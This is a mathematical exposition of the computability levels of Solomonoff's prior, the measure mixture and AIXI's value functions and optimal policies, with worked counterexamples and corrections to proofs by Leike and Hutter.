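The formulas differ when the two sides are equal. Infinitely many programs print any given nonempty string, so φ(x, ℓ) always stays below M(x). When y is empty and q = 1, the Π2 form means that the estimate of M(x) keeps growing, which is true, while the Σ2 form means that some estimate is larger than all later ones, which is false. The Σ2 form gives the right answer, since M(x | x) = 1 is not greater than 1. For nonempty x and positive q, the Π2 form expresses "at least q".

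M_norm and its conditional probabilities come from values of M by finitely many sums, products and quotients with positive denominators, so they are also limit computable.

For the lower bounds, M(x | ε) = M(x) because M(ε) = 1. If conditional M were upper semicomputable, M would be too, and so M would be estimable, which it is not. A separate argument shows that conditional M is not lower semicomputable. Leike and Hutter's original proof used a theorem about sequences in which every second symbol repeats the one before it. The thesis replaces it with a shorter proof by Tom Sterkenburg, which goes roughly as follows.

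Suppose that a machine could approximate every conditional probability from below. Starting from the string x built so far, it searches for a continuation y after which the next symbol is 0 with probability greater than 1/2. Such a y exists, because after enough 0s in a row M expects another 0. The machine can also confirm that it has found one, since it only has to wait until a lower bound exceeds 1/2. It then extends x by y and a 1, and starts the next search. The infinite sequence built in this way is computable, so the conditional probability of its next symbol must converge to 1. Yet each of the infinitely many 1s added after a search had probability below 1/2. (The thesis searches for a probability of at least 1/2, which lower bounds alone can't always confirm, so the inequality should be strict.)

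Lower bounds are enough for this proof because we can choose y. Unlike the construction of the adversarial sequence, the proof does not require deciding which symbol is less likely.

### The measure mixture is Π2

S(x, n) never increases with n, because M is a semimeasure, so M̄(x) is the greatest lower bound of these sums. In the translation of operations into quantifiers, an infimum gives a ∀ and a lower semicomputable term gives an ∃. Let S_k(x, n) be the sum of φ(xy, k) over all y of length n. Then

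M̄(x) ≥ q ⇔ ∀n ∀r < q ∃k S_k(x, n) > r.

This is a Π2 condition.

Leike and Hutter use a shorter equivalence:

M̄(x) > q ⇔ ∀n ∃k S_k(x, n) > q.

This form fails if M̄(x) equals q but every S(x, n) is greater than q. This happens with x empty and q = 1/2 on a simple monotone machine. If the first input bit is 0, the machine prints 0s forever. If the first bit is 1, it prints a 0 for each further 1 it reads and stops printing permanently at the next 0. It prints at least n symbols with probability 1/2 + 2^(−n−1), which is greater than 1/2 for every n but has limit 1/2.

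This machine is not universal. For a universal machine, M̄(x) is never rational, as we will see below, so the borderline case never arises and Leike and Hutter's formula is correct. Their proof doesn't mention this condition.

We can prove the upper bounds for the other three quantities, M̄_norm(x) = M̄(x)/M̄(ε) and both conditional versions, by adding an oracle. A machine with oracle 0′ can estimate each S(x, n) to any precision, so it can approximate M̄(x) from above. The quotient of two functions that can be approximated this way is limit computable with oracle 0′, and therefore Δ3, provided the denominator is positive. The denominators here are positive because for every x some program prints x and then 0s forever.

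The two conditional versions are the same function, since the constant M̄(ε) cancels in M̄_norm(xy)/M̄_norm(x). When x is empty, this function is M̄_norm. So a lower bound for M̄_norm applies to all three entries at Δ3.

### A universal machine that encodes TOT

To show that M̄ need not be limit computable, Leike and Hutter build a universal machine whose measure mixture contains the answers to a Π2 question. They start from an arbitrary Π2 set that is not Δ2, and TOT will serve. Let U be any universal monotone machine, and let V do the following:

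- If the input begins with e + 1 ones and then a 0, V prints these same symbols, followed by one more 0 each time it finds that program e halts on the next of the inputs 0, 1, 2, ….
- If the input begins with 00, V runs U on the rest.
- If the input begins with 01, V runs U on the rest but swaps 0s and 1s in the output.

V is universal because it can simulate U after the code word 00.

For each e, let a be the string of e + 1 ones followed by a 0, and let b be the string of e + 1 zeros followed by a 1. Swapping 0s and 1s turns a into b. The inputs that begin with 00 and 01 therefore contribute the same total to M̄(a) and M̄(b), namely a quarter of the sum of the two values that U gives these strings. None of the other inputs contributes to M̄(b). To M̄(a), they contribute 2^(−e−2) if e is in TOT, because the output is then infinite, and nothing otherwise. So for the machine V,

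M̄(a) − M̄(b) = 2^(−e−2) if e is in TOT, and 0 if it is not.

The unknown contributions of U cancel in this difference. If M̄ were limit computable, we could approximate the difference and check at each stage whether the approximation exceeds 2^(−e−3), which is half the gap. For every e, the answer would eventually stop changing, so TOT would be a Δ2 set. TOT is not Δ2, so M̄ is not limit computable for V.

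Leike and Hutter's paper uses half the gap as its threshold, though it prints the two terms of the difference in the wrong order. The thesis keeps that order but tests whether the difference is at least 2^(−e−2). For e in TOT the true difference is exactly this number, so the approximations may keep crossing the threshold forever and the answers need not settle. Using half the gap instead repairs the proof.

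Dividing by M̄(ε), which is less than 1, widens the gap, so the same argument works for M̄_norm. Since M̄_norm is a measure, approximating it from one side with oracle 0′ would be enough to estimate it with that oracle. So for V, M̄_norm is neither Σ2 nor Π2.

### Do these bounds hold for every universal machine?

V is built so that the program for e has a known place in the input and everything else cancels. An arbitrary universal machine has no such symmetry. Leike and Hutter leave open whether their lower bounds for M̄ and M̄_norm hold for every universal machine, but they expect the bounds to hold.

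M̄ is not limit computable for any universal monotone machine. Barmpalias, Cenzer and Porter (2016), in *Random numbers as probabilities of machine behaviour*, prove that the probability of infinite output on any such machine is *2-random*, which means random even relative to the halting problem. This probability is M̄(ε), so no machine with oracle 0′ can estimate M̄(ε) to arbitrary precision, as limit computability would require.

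We can also prove the part about computability directly, for every string x. Suppose a machine with oracle 0′ could estimate the single number M̄(x). Let T be the monotone machine that reads e ones and then a 0, prints x, and then runs program e on the inputs 0, 1, 2, … in turn, printing a 0 each time e halts. The universal machine U simulates T after reading some code word σ. The inputs to U that make T run program e are those that begin with σ, e ones and a 0, so their total weight is w_e = 2^(−|σ|−e−1).

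The difference S(x, n) − M̄(x) is the probability that U prints x and at least n more symbols but eventually stops printing. It goes to 0 as n grows. By assumption, the machine with oracle 0′ can estimate this difference, so it can find an n for which the difference is less than w_e. If T, working with program e, printed n or more 0s after x and then stopped, this alone would contribute w_e to the difference. So T either prints fewer than n of these 0s or continues forever. The machine can determine which by using the oracle to check whether e halts on each of the inputs 0, …, n − 1, and e is in TOT exactly when it halts on all of them. But no machine with oracle 0′ can decide TOT, so none can estimate M̄(x).

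It follows that M̄(x) is irrational for every x and every universal machine, which was the missing condition in Leike and Hutter's Π2 formula.

The definition of "universal" matters here. Like us, Barmpalias and colleagues require a universal machine to reproduce every other machine exactly after a code word. The theory of Kolmogorov complexity, which measures a string by the length of its shortest program, often uses a weaker notion, *optimality*, which only requires that shortest programs be at most a constant longer than on any other machine. Barmpalias and colleagues cite a result of Becher, Figueira, Grigorieff and Miller that an optimal machine can have a rational halting probability. The halting probability of a machine that is universal in the stronger sense is always random.

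Neither proof carries over to M̄_norm, because a quotient of two uncomputable numbers can be computable. For example, a universal machine can use its first input bit to decide whether to swap 0s and 1s in the output of U, and run U on the rest of the input. By symmetry, this machine has M̄(0) = M̄(1), so M̄_norm(0) is exactly 1/2, although no machine with oracle 0′ can estimate M̄(0) or M̄(ε). A proof of a lower bound for M̄_norm has to compare the values of many strings, as the proof for V does. Leike and Hutter's bounds for M̄_norm and for the conditional measure mixture therefore still depend on their special machine.

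Even where the level is the same for every universal machine, the exact difficulty may vary. All universal machines have halting probabilities that are Turing equivalent to the halting problem, so an oracle for one is enough to compute the others. Barmpalias and colleagues show that this equivalence generally fails for the probabilities of properties that need more than one quantifier. *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* (2017) notes that, for properties above halting, even whether the probability is computable can depend strongly on the universal machine. A lower bound proved for one universal machine is therefore weak evidence about the others for such properties, and the bound for M̄ needed its own proof.

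## Why do two definitions of AIXI's value have different levels?

AIXI's world model assigns some probability to the world ending, so a definition of expected reward must specify whether rewards earned before the end count. The *recursive value* counts them, and an ordinary machine can approximate it in the limit. The *iterative value* counts rewards only from histories that go on forever, and in general no ordinary machine can approximate it in this way.

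### Environments and the universal mixture

At each step t = 1, 2, 3, … the agent chooses an action a_t and receives a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t. Leike and Hutter assume there are finitely many actions and percepts and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. A *history* is a finite list a₁e₁a₂e₂… of actions and percepts, and a *policy* maps each history to the next action.

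An *environment* ν assigns to each history h the probability ν(h) that the percepts in h occur if the agent takes the actions in h. It is a *chronological semimeasure*, which means that for every history h and every action a,

ν(h) ≥ ∑ₑ ν(hae).

(Here ∑ means a sum, not a level.) "Chronological" means that percepts do not depend on later actions. The inequality holds for each action separately because ν is not a joint probability of actions and percepts. With two actions, the values ν(hae) over all a and e can sum to 2ν(h). If the inequality is strict, the missing probability is the chance that no further percept arrives after h and a. Leike and Hutter informally interpret this as the environment ending, but their proofs don't use this interpretation.

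AIXI considers all lower semicomputable environments at once. Its *universal mixture* is

ξ(h) = ∑_ν w_ν · ν(h),

where the weights w_ν are positive, add up to at most 1 and come from a universal machine. Like Solomonoff's prior M, ξ is lower semicomputable. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, also writes it as a sum over programs that read the actions in h and print the percepts. Some of these programs stop printing, so ξ loses probability just as M does.

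A *discount function* γ keeps the total reward finite by multiplying the reward at each step t by a weight γ_t ≥ 0, where the sum Γ_t = γ_t + γ_{t+1} + … is finite. Dividing the discounted total from step t onward by Γ_t keeps the value between 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter's paper allows any lower semicomputable γ, while the thesis requires γ to be computable.

### Two ways to weight a reward

Fix a policy and a history h of length t − 1, and let the policy choose the actions from step t on. The iterative value of the policy is

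lim_{m→∞} ∑ ν(h a_t e_t … a_m e_m) · (γ_t r_t + … + γ_m r_m) / (Γ_t ν(h)),

where the sum runs over all percepts e_t, …, e_m. Its recursive value is

∑_{k≥t} ∑ ν(h a_t e_t … a_k e_k) · γ_k r_k / (Γ_t ν(h)),

where the inner sum runs over e_t, …, e_k. The recursive value weights the reward at step k by the probability of reaching step k. The iterative value weights it by the probability of reaching a later step m, and then lets m go to infinity. If the environment ends after step k, the reward at step k drops out of the iterative value.

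For the best possible value we also have to choose the actions. The agent sees e_t before it chooses a_{t+1}, so maxima over actions alternate with sums over percepts. This calculation has the name *expectimax*. The optimal iterative value is

V_it(h) = lim_{m→∞} max_{a_t} ∑_{e_t} … max_{a_m} ∑_{e_m} ν(h a_t e_t … a_m e_m) · (γ_t r_t + … + γ_m r_m) / (Γ_t ν(h)),

and the optimal recursive value satisfies

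V_rec(h) = max_a ∑ₑ [ν(hae)/ν(h)] · (γ_t r + Γ_{t+1} V_rec(hae)) / Γ_t,

where r is the reward in e. The name "recursive" comes from this equation, in which the value of a history depends on the values of its continuations. Both formulas need ν(h) > 0, which the universal mixture guarantees for every history.

Marcus Hutter used the iterative form in his 2005 book on AIXI. Leike and Hutter explain it as a natural adaptation of minimax search, the standard method for two-player games, to an environment that behaves randomly. Their 2015 paper uses V for the iterative value and W for the recursive one, but the thesis swaps the two letters.

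### A world that ends

Leike and Hutter show the difference between the two definitions with an environment in which only the first action matters. Action α gives a reward of 1, and then the world ends. Action β gives a small reward, here 0.1, and the world continues forever with no further reward. Let γ_t = 2⁻ᵗ, so that Γ₁ = 1 and the first reward has weight 1/2.

| Steps included | α, iterative | β, iterative | α, recursive | β, recursive |
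|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| all | 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

After α there is no second percept, so every continuation of length 2 has probability 0. The iterative calculation multiplies the reward already received by this 0, so an agent that maximizes the iterative value chooses β and gets a tenth of the reward it could have had. Maximizing the iterative value is therefore not the same as maximizing expected reward, and replacing 0.1 with a smaller number makes the loss as close to total as we like.

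Leike and Hutter say that the iterative value "conditions on surviving forever". In probability theory, conditioning would also divide by the probability of survival, which the iterative value does not do. If an environment ends immediately with probability 1/2 and otherwise gives a reward of 1 forever, its iterative value is 1/2, whereas conditioning on survival would give 1.

If α's world ended after step 1000 instead, the iterative calculation would give α the value 0.5 for every m up to 1000 and 0 for every larger m. Looking ahead m steps cannot rule out that the environment ends later, which would remove the earlier rewards from the value.

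### The iterative value is Π2

Leike and Hutter's upper bound uses the same translation of limits into quantifiers as before. Let f(m) be the expectimax expression in V_it(h) before we take the limit and divide, and let c = q · Γ_t · ν(h) for some q ≥ 0. Since rewards are nonnegative, f(m) comes from lower semicomputable quantities by sums, maxima and products of nonnegative numbers. It is therefore lower semicomputable, and so is c. Let φ(m, k) approach f(m) from below as k grows, and let ψ(ℓ) approach c from below as ℓ grows. The proof starts from V_it(h) > q and rewrites it in four steps:

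1. Multiply by the denominator: lim f(m) > c.
2. Write out the limit: ∀m₀ ∃m ≥ m₀ f(m) > c.
3. Search for a lower bound on f(m): ∀m₀ ∃m ≥ m₀ ∃k φ(m, k) > c.
4. Replace c by its approximations: ∀ℓ ∀m₀ ∃m ≥ m₀ ∃k φ(m, k) > ψ(ℓ).

The two universal quantifiers merge, and the two existential quantifiers merge because the search for k directly follows the choice of m. The result is a ∀∃ formula, which is Π2.

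Steps 2 and 4 are equivalences only if V_it(h) is not exactly q. Step 2 has the usual borderline problem of limits, and in step 4 different values of ℓ may use different values of m and k, so f(m) need not exceed c for any single m. With a small margin, the last formula expresses "at least q" exactly:

V_it(h) ≥ q ⇔ ∀ℓ ∀m₀ ∃m ≥ m₀ ∃k φ(m, k) > ψ(ℓ) − 2^(−ℓ).

So the iterative value is Π2-computable, and a machine with oracle 0′ can approximate it from above.

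We can also see this bound by writing the limit as an infimum. Let g(m) be the same expression as f(m), except that every history that lasts until step m also gets Γ_{m+1}, the most reward it could still receive. Going from m to m + 1 replaces an assumed reward of 1 with an actual reward of at most 1, and some probability may be lost, so g(m) never increases. Since g(m) and f(m) differ by at most Γ_{m+1}, which goes to 0, the limit of f(m) exists and equals the infimum of the g(m). A machine can approximate each g(m) from below, so the infimum gives the ∀ and the approximation gives the ∃. The measure mixture M̄ is Π2 for the same reason, since it also excludes everything that stops.

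No better bound holds for all environments, as the following example shows. The environment's percepts don't depend on the agent's actions. It picks a program e with probability 2^(−e−1) and outputs the code of e in its observations, with zero reward. Then it runs e on the inputs 0, 1, 2, … in turn and gives reward 1 each time e halts. If e never halts on one of these inputs, the next percept never arrives. This environment is lower semicomputable because a machine can confirm each halt. Once the code of e has been output, the iterative value is 1 if e is in TOT, the Π2-complete set of programs that halt on every input, and 0 otherwise. An ordinary machine that approximated the iterative value in the limit could therefore decide TOT in the limit, which is impossible because TOT is not Δ2.

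### "Greater than q" is harder

With the strict inequality, the condition can be one level higher. Suppose the environment announces e as before and also draws a hidden number b with probability 2^(−b−1). It runs e on b, b + 1, b + 2, … and again gives reward 1 each time e halts. A history goes on forever exactly when e halts on b and on every larger input. If 2 is the only input on which e does not halt, the history goes on forever for every b ≥ 3, and the iterative value is 1/16 + 1/32 + … = 1/8. In general, the value is positive exactly when e halts on all but finitely many inputs. The set of such programs is Σ3-complete, so in this environment "V_it(h) > 0" is not a Π2 condition.

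The formula from step 4 fails for a program that halts on every input except the powers of 2. For q = 0, the formula requires f(m) > 0 for arbitrarily large m. The program halts on 5 to 7, 9 to 15, 17 to 31 and so on, so for every m some choice of b lasts until step m, and the requirement is met. But no b lasts forever, so the value is 0.

Leike and Hutter use a mixture of this kind in their paper to prove a lower bound for policies. They also define Π2-computability by the strict inequality, and under that definition this environment is a counterexample to their Π2 bound. The bound is correct for "at least q", but for "greater than q" the level is Σ3, since V_it(h) > q holds exactly when V_it(h) ≥ r for some rational r > q.

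### The recursive value is limit computable

To calculate the recursive value, we can start from the empty sum and add one step of look-ahead at a time. Let N_m(h) be the best expected discounted reward from step t up to step m, multiplied by ν(h). It is 0 if h already has m steps, and otherwise

N_m(h) = max_a ∑ₑ (γ_t r · ν(hae) + N_m(hae)).

Leike and Hutter write all the maxima and sums in front of a single sum of rewards. Taken literally, that expression counts an early reward once for every possible sequence of later percepts. The nested form avoids this repeated counting.

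Since rewards are nonnegative, a longer look-ahead adds terms that are at least 0 and takes nothing away, so N_m(h) never decreases with m. Its limit is therefore a supremum, and

lim N_m(h) > q ⇔ ∃m N_m(h) > q.

Each N_m(h) is lower semicomputable, so the condition on the right contains a second ∃, which merges with the first. The numerator of V_rec(h) is therefore Σ1. The denominator Γ_t ν(h) is also lower semicomputable. The quotient of two lower semicomputable functions is limit computable when the denominator is positive, so V_rec is Δ2.

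Consider an environment that announces a program e, then runs it on 0, 1, 2, … in turn and gives a reward each time it halts. Suppose e halts on the first n inputs and not on the next one. With γ_t = 2⁻ᵗ, the recursive value after the announcement is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, and it is 1 if e is in TOT. A machine can approximate this value from below by counting halts. Under both definitions, the value is at least 1 exactly when e is in TOT, so deciding whether it is at least 1 is equally hard. But under the iterative definition every program outside TOT has value 0, so a close enough approximation of the value decides TOT. Under the recursive definition such a program can have a value as close to 1 as we like, so no fixed accuracy is enough to distinguish it from a program in TOT.

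| Value | At least q | Greater than q | Can an ordinary machine approximate it in the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| iterative | Π2 | Σ3 | not for every environment |
| recursive | Π2 | Σ2 | yes |

Discounting gives a second proof that the recursive value is Δ2. A machine with oracle 0′ can estimate ν, γ and Γ to any precision. To estimate V_rec(h) within ε, it searches for an m with Γ_{m+1}/Γ_t < ε/2 and plans only up to step m, because later rewards can change the value by at most ε/2. The remaining calculation is finite, so the machine can do it with an error below ε/2. By the limit lemma, an ordinary machine can then approximate V_rec in the limit. Stopping at step m does not work for the iterative value. Discounting limits the reward the agent can gain after step m, but the agent loses all the reward it earned before if the environment ends after step m.

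### What each assumption does

The recursive value stays Δ2 even if some rewards are negative, because the proof by discounting only needs bounded rewards. But we lose the Σ1 bound on the numerator. Leike's thesis says that its computability results need nonnegative rewards, and its proof for the recursive value does need them, since N_m(h) could otherwise fall as m grows.

The iterative value depends more heavily on the assumption. If the environment that runs e on 0, 1, 2, … gives a reward of −1 for each halt instead of 1, the iterative value after the announcement is −1 when e is in TOT and 0 otherwise. The value is then at least −1/2 exactly when e is not in TOT. This condition is Σ2 but not Π2, so the Π2 bound fails.

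Negative rewards also change what the agent prefers, because the recursive value treats the end of the world like a reward of 0 forever. Suppose that α pays 0.1 and ends the world, while β pays 0.4 at every step. With γ_t = 2⁻ᵗ, their recursive values are 0.05 and 0.4. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the values become −0.45 and −0.6, so the agent prefers to end the world. Adding a constant to all rewards is harmless only if the environment never ends. Wyeth and Hutter credit Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) with rigorously treating missing probability as a move to a state of zero reward, and with observing that agents whose rewards are all negative behave suicidally.

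Stopping the calculation at the end of a finite lifetime lowers the level of the iterative value, but a discount function that becomes 0 at that point is not enough. For an agent whose rewards count only in the first m steps, Leike and Hutter set γ_t = 1 up to step m and γ_t = 0 afterwards, and state that the iterative value is Δ2. Their proof stops the calculation at step m, which leaves a finite expectimax over lower semicomputable terms, divided by a lower semicomputable denominator, so the bound is correct for that calculation. But their definition of the iterative value keeps the limit over all steps even for this discount function, and that limit also excludes histories that end after the agent's lifetime. Suppose the environment gives reward 1 at the first step after it outputs e and no reward later, but continues only as long as e keeps halting. If the agent's lifetime ends with this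 reward, the definition with the limit again gives 1 if e is in TOT and 0 otherwise.

With the cut-off, both values are limit computable, but they can still differ. If the agent in the world-ending example has a lifetime of two steps, α has iterative value 0 and recursive value 0.5, while β has value 0.05 under both definitions.

If the environment ν never loses probability, meaning it cannot end, the chance of reaching step k equals the total chance of all continuations up to any later step, so the two definitions give the same value. If the discount function is also computable, this value is estimable. Every lower semicomputable measure is estimable, including ν, so a machine can choose a look-ahead m that leaves out as little reward as required and do the finite calculation without an oracle.

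This does not help AIXI, because even if the real world never ends, AIXI plans with ξ, which includes environments that do. Leike and Hutter decline to debate whether an environment should have a positive chance of ending. They prefer the recursive value because it has a lower level.

### Utilities instead of rewards

Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum of rewards with a *utility function* u, which assigns a number to a whole history. They then have to interpret the missing probability, and they compare two ways to do so.

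On the first reading, missing probability is a chance of death. Let ν^π(x) be the probability of the history x when policy π acts in environment ν. Wyeth and Hutter prove that there is exactly one probability measure P on finite and infinite histories under which, for every x, the history begins with x with probability ν^π(x). Under P, the probability that the history ends at x is the amount of probability that ν^π loses there. The value of a policy is then the ordinary expected utility under P, so u must also assign a utility to histories that stop.

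On the second reading, missing probability is ignorance about how the history goes on. There are then many candidate probability measures, one for each way of distributing the missing probability among the possible continuations. A cautious agent takes the lowest expected utility that any of them gives. For a nonnegative utility function this minimum equals the *Choquet integral*, which comes from the theory of imprecise probability:

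∫₀^∞ ν^π(u ≥ b) db.

Here ν^π(u ≥ b) is the guaranteed probability, under ν^π, that utility is at least b. For an ordinary probability measure, this formula gives the usual expected value. For a semimeasure, Wyeth and Hutter show that it equals the expected utility under P if each history that stops gets the utility of its worst possible continuation.

With rewards, the worst continuation is usually one that pays nothing. If the possible rewards are nonnegative and include 0, the Choquet integral of the discounted reward sum is exactly the recursive value. If 0 is not a possible reward, the two can differ. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which action 1 pays 1 and action 2 pays 2, but after action 2 the percept arrives only with probability 1/2. Let γ_t = 2⁻ᵗ. Always choosing 1 has the value 1 under every definition. Always choosing 2 has the recursive value

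2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

For the Choquet integral, even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step, which guarantees a total of 1. The extra reward of 1 at step t has probability 2⁻ᵗ and discount 2⁻ᵗ, so the extra rewards add 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3. The total is 4/3, and the cautious agent chooses the dangerous action. If we add 0 to the list of possible rewards, the total falls back to 2/3, even though this environment never gives a reward of 0.

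### Why the Choquet version does better

Wyeth and Hutter prove that if u is continuous, nonnegative and lower semicomputable, and ν^π is lower semicomputable, then the value of π under the Choquet integral is lower semicomputable (Σ1). If ν is lower semicomputable, the best Choquet value over all policies is also Σ1. *Continuous* means that a long enough initial part of a history, and everything that could follow it, has utility as close as we like to that of the whole history. Without this condition there may be no best policy. For example, suppose an agent gets utility 1 − 1/t if it first uses a certain action at step t, and 0 if it never uses it. Whichever step the agent chooses, a later one would give more utility.

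For ordinary expected utility, where the history may actually end, Wyeth and Hutter give no general level. They show only that the value need not be lower semicomputable, even if u is continuous and estimable. Their example negates nonnegative rewards that include 0, which makes the value upper semicomputable and typically not lower semicomputable.

We can get an upper bound for estimable, continuous u in the same way as for the recursive value. Given ε, a machine with oracle 0′ can search for a length n such that no continuation of a history of length n changes the utility by more than ε. Such an n exists because u is continuous and there are finitely many actions and percepts. Any violation appears in a finite history, so the oracle can decide whether one exists. The machine then only has to estimate a finite sum. Ordinary expected utility is therefore Δ2 for such u, compared with Σ1 for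 the Choquet integral.

To see where the improvement comes from, let x⁻ be the history x without its last action and percept. If u is continuous, we can build up the expected utility step by step:

expected utility = u(empty history) + ∑ₓ ν^π(x) · (u(x) − u(x⁻)),

where x runs over all nonempty histories in order of length. As a machine finds better lower bounds on ν^π(x), the term for x goes up if the last step raised the utility and down if it lowered it. With a negative reward the last step lowers the utility, so the approximation may fall. The Choquet integral replaces u(x) by the worst utility that can still follow x. This worst case can only improve as the history grows, because fewer continuations remain. Every difference in the sum is then at least 0, and better lower bounds on ν^π never reduce the total. Better lower bounds on u never reduce the Choquet integral either.

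The iterative value also fits the first reading, but its utility function is discontinuous. This function assigns utility 0 to every history that stops and the full discounted reward to every history that goes on forever. If a history has reward 1 at every step, its utility is positive, but every finite part of it has utility 0. The finite parts therefore never get close to the final utility, and the search for a suitable n fails.

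The Σ1 result holds for values that the agent calculates at the start. Conditioning on a history divides by its probability, which often destroys lower semicomputability, as it did for M. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the agent can avoid this division. A policy that is optimal at the start remains optimal later, except after histories of probability 0. After observing h, the agent can therefore maximize the utility restricted to histories that begin with h, without rescaling it. They add that the Σ1 result does not improve on Leike and Hutter's limit-computable approximations to AIXI, which need only a Δ2 value. The result can help prove that AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI that searches for proofs about the values of programs, converges to AIXI.

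The better level is not an argument for the cautious rule. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death, but they concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

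## What does choosing the best action add?

To choose the best action, an agent must compare the values of the available actions. A machine that can estimate two real numbers to any accuracy can tell which is larger, unless they are equal. Because of possible ties, an exactly optimal policy can be up to one level above the value function it maximizes. A policy that tolerates a small loss doesn't need the extra level.

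### Policies as sets

To give a policy π a level, we encode its graph, the set of pairs (h, a) with π(h) = a. As we saw for Π2, a policy with finitely many actions picks action a exactly when it picks none of the others. Leike and Hutter conclude that a policy whose graph is Σn or Πn is Δn.

Only the Πn case needs finitely many actions. In the Σn case, "π(h) ≠ a" means that π(h) = a′ for some a′ ≠ a, which is a Σn condition however many actions there are. For a counterexample to the Πn case with infinitely many actions, let π(e) be t if program e, started on its own code, halts at step t ≥ 1, and 0 if it never halts. A machine can decide whether π(e) = t for any t ≥ 1, and "π(e) = 0" is Π1, so the graph is Π1. But computing π would decide the halting set K, so the graph is not Δ1.

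With finitely many actions, the only possible upper bounds for policies are therefore Δ1, Δ2, Δ3 and so on. By Post's theorem, a policy is Δn exactly when a machine with oracle 0⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ can compute it.

### A tie that decides halting

Suppose an environment outputs the code of a program e and then offers a choice between actions α and β. Action α has value 1/2. Action β has value 1/2 + 2⁻ᵗ if e, run on its own code, halts at step t, and 1/2 if it never halts. The environment could achieve this by giving reward 1 at every later step with probability equal to β's value, and otherwise reward 0 at every later step. Both values are estimable because 2⁻ᵗ, taken as 0 if e never halts, is estimable.

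If the agent breaks ties in favor of α, then after the history that announces e, it picks β exactly when e is in K, so no machine can compute its policy. If we write e for that history, the policy's graph contains (e, β) for every e in K and (e, α) for every e outside K. This is the tagged set that separated Δ2 from the levels below it, so the policy is neither Σ1 nor Π1.

An agent that breaks ties in favor of β always picks β here, and this policy is also optimal and trivially computable. The tie-breaking rule therefore affects the level of the agent's policy, although Leike and Hutter call the choice of rule irrelevant because it doesn't change the agent's value.

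After a small change to the environment, no tie-breaking rule makes an optimal policy computable. The environment announces a program e, and both actions are worth 1/2 unless e halts on its own code at some step t and outputs the name of an action, in which case that action is worth only 1/2 − 2⁻ᵗ. Suppose a machine could compute an optimal policy. Let d be the program that, on input e, outputs the name of the action the policy takes after the environment announces e. Run on its own code, d names the action the policy takes after the environment announces d. That action is therefore worth less than the other one, so the policy is not optimal.

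### Exact choice costs at most one level

Write V(ha) for the best value of any policy that takes action a after history h. Leike and Hutter prove that if V is Δn-computable, some optimal policy is Δn+1. Put the actions in a fixed order of preference for ties, and let π(h) = a if

- V(ha) > V(ha′) for every action a′ that comes before a in the order, and
- V(ha) ≥ V(ha′) for every action a′ that comes after a.

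The first condition is Σn and the second is Πn, so both conditions and their conjunction are Δn+1. A machine with oracle 0⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ can search for a proof that one value is strictly greater than another by estimating both more and more precisely. One query to 0⁽ⁿ⁾ determines whether this search ever succeeds.

This proof constructs a policy whose every action begins a best plan. Leike and Hutter define an optimal policy as one that attains the best possible value after every history. For the recursive value, the two notions agree. For the iterative value, which discards the rewards of all histories that stop, an optimal policy may not exist.

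For example, suppose the first percept always includes a reward of 1. At step 2, α gives a reward of 0, and the world goes on forever without further reward. β gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, and the world then goes on forever without further reward. With probability 1/2, β ends the world instead. Let γ_t = 2⁻ᵗ.

| Iterative value calculated | Plan with α at step 2 | Plan with β at step 2 |
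|---|---|---|
| at the start | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| after the first percept | 0 | 1/4 |

At the start, the best plan is to take α and protect the first reward. After the first percept, the calculation no longer includes that reward, and the best plan is to take β. No policy is best at both times. For iterative agents, we therefore call a policy "optimal" if each action is the first step of a best plan at the time it is taken. Leike and Hutter's formula also selects actions this way.

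### A small tolerance removes the cost

A policy is *ε-optimal* if its value is within ε of the best possible value after every history. Leike and Hutter prove that if V is Δn-computable, some ε-optimal policy is also Δn. A machine with oracle 0⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ estimates V(ha) for every action a and picks the action with the highest estimate. In the first example above, if e has not halted after seven steps, β is better than α by less than 0.01. An agent that tolerates a loss of 0.01 can then pick either action.

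Leike and Hutter's proof uses estimates with an error below ε/2, which guarantees that each choice loses less than ε if the agent acts optimally from then on. But the agent chooses at every step, and the losses can add up. Suppose that at every step action α gives a reward of 0.09 and action β gives 0, and that each reward counts 0.99 times as much as the one before. Taking β once and then α forever is worth 0.0891 instead of 0.09. With ε = 0.001, the estimates may rank β above α. If this happens at every step, the agent gets 0 instead of 0.09, a loss of 90 times ε.

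We can repair the proof by shrinking the tolerance over time. At step t, let the machine estimate each value with an error below ε · 2^(−t−2), so that the choice at step t loses less than ε · 2^(−t−1). A loss at a later step k counts with the factor Γ_k/Γ_t, which is at most 1. If V(h) is the best value after a history h of length t − 1 and V^π(h) is the value of this policy, then

V(h) − V^π(h) ≤ ∑_{k≥t} (Γ_k/Γ_t) · ε · 2^(−k−1) ≤ ε/2.

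(The printed proof also treats "q is within ε/2 of V(ha)" as a Δn condition, although in general it is only Σn. Defining the policy by the output of one fixed oracle program avoids this problem.)

Leike and Hutter add that ε may go to 0 over time at any computable rate. For example, keeping the error below 2^(−t−2) at each step t limits the total loss from step t onward to 2⁻ᵗ. Such a policy comes as close to optimal as we like, but it may still choose a different action from the exactly optimal policy when the actions' values are very close.

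This repair applies to the recursive value. For iterative agents, "ε-optimal" has to mean that every action the agent takes begins a plan whose value is within ε of the best. With that definition, the original one-step tolerance is enough.

### AIMU, AINU and AIXI

Leike and Hutter give names to three kinds of optimal agent. *AIMU* is optimal for a known environment μ that never stops, which means that μ is a measure. *AINU* is optimal for an environment ν that may be any lower semicomputable chronological semimeasure, so it may stop. AIXI is the special case of AINU in which ν is the universal mixture ξ. Their results are:

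| Agent | Value | Horizon | Optimal | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMU | either | either | Δ2 | Δ1 |
| AINU | iterative | discounted | Δ4, Σ3-hard | Δ3, Π2-hard |
| AINU | iterative | finite lifetime | Δ3, Π2-hard | Δ2, Σ1-hard |
| AINU | recursive | either | Δ3, Π2-hard | Δ2, Σ1-hard |
| AIXI | iterative | discounted | Δ4, Π2-hard | Δ3, Π2-hard |
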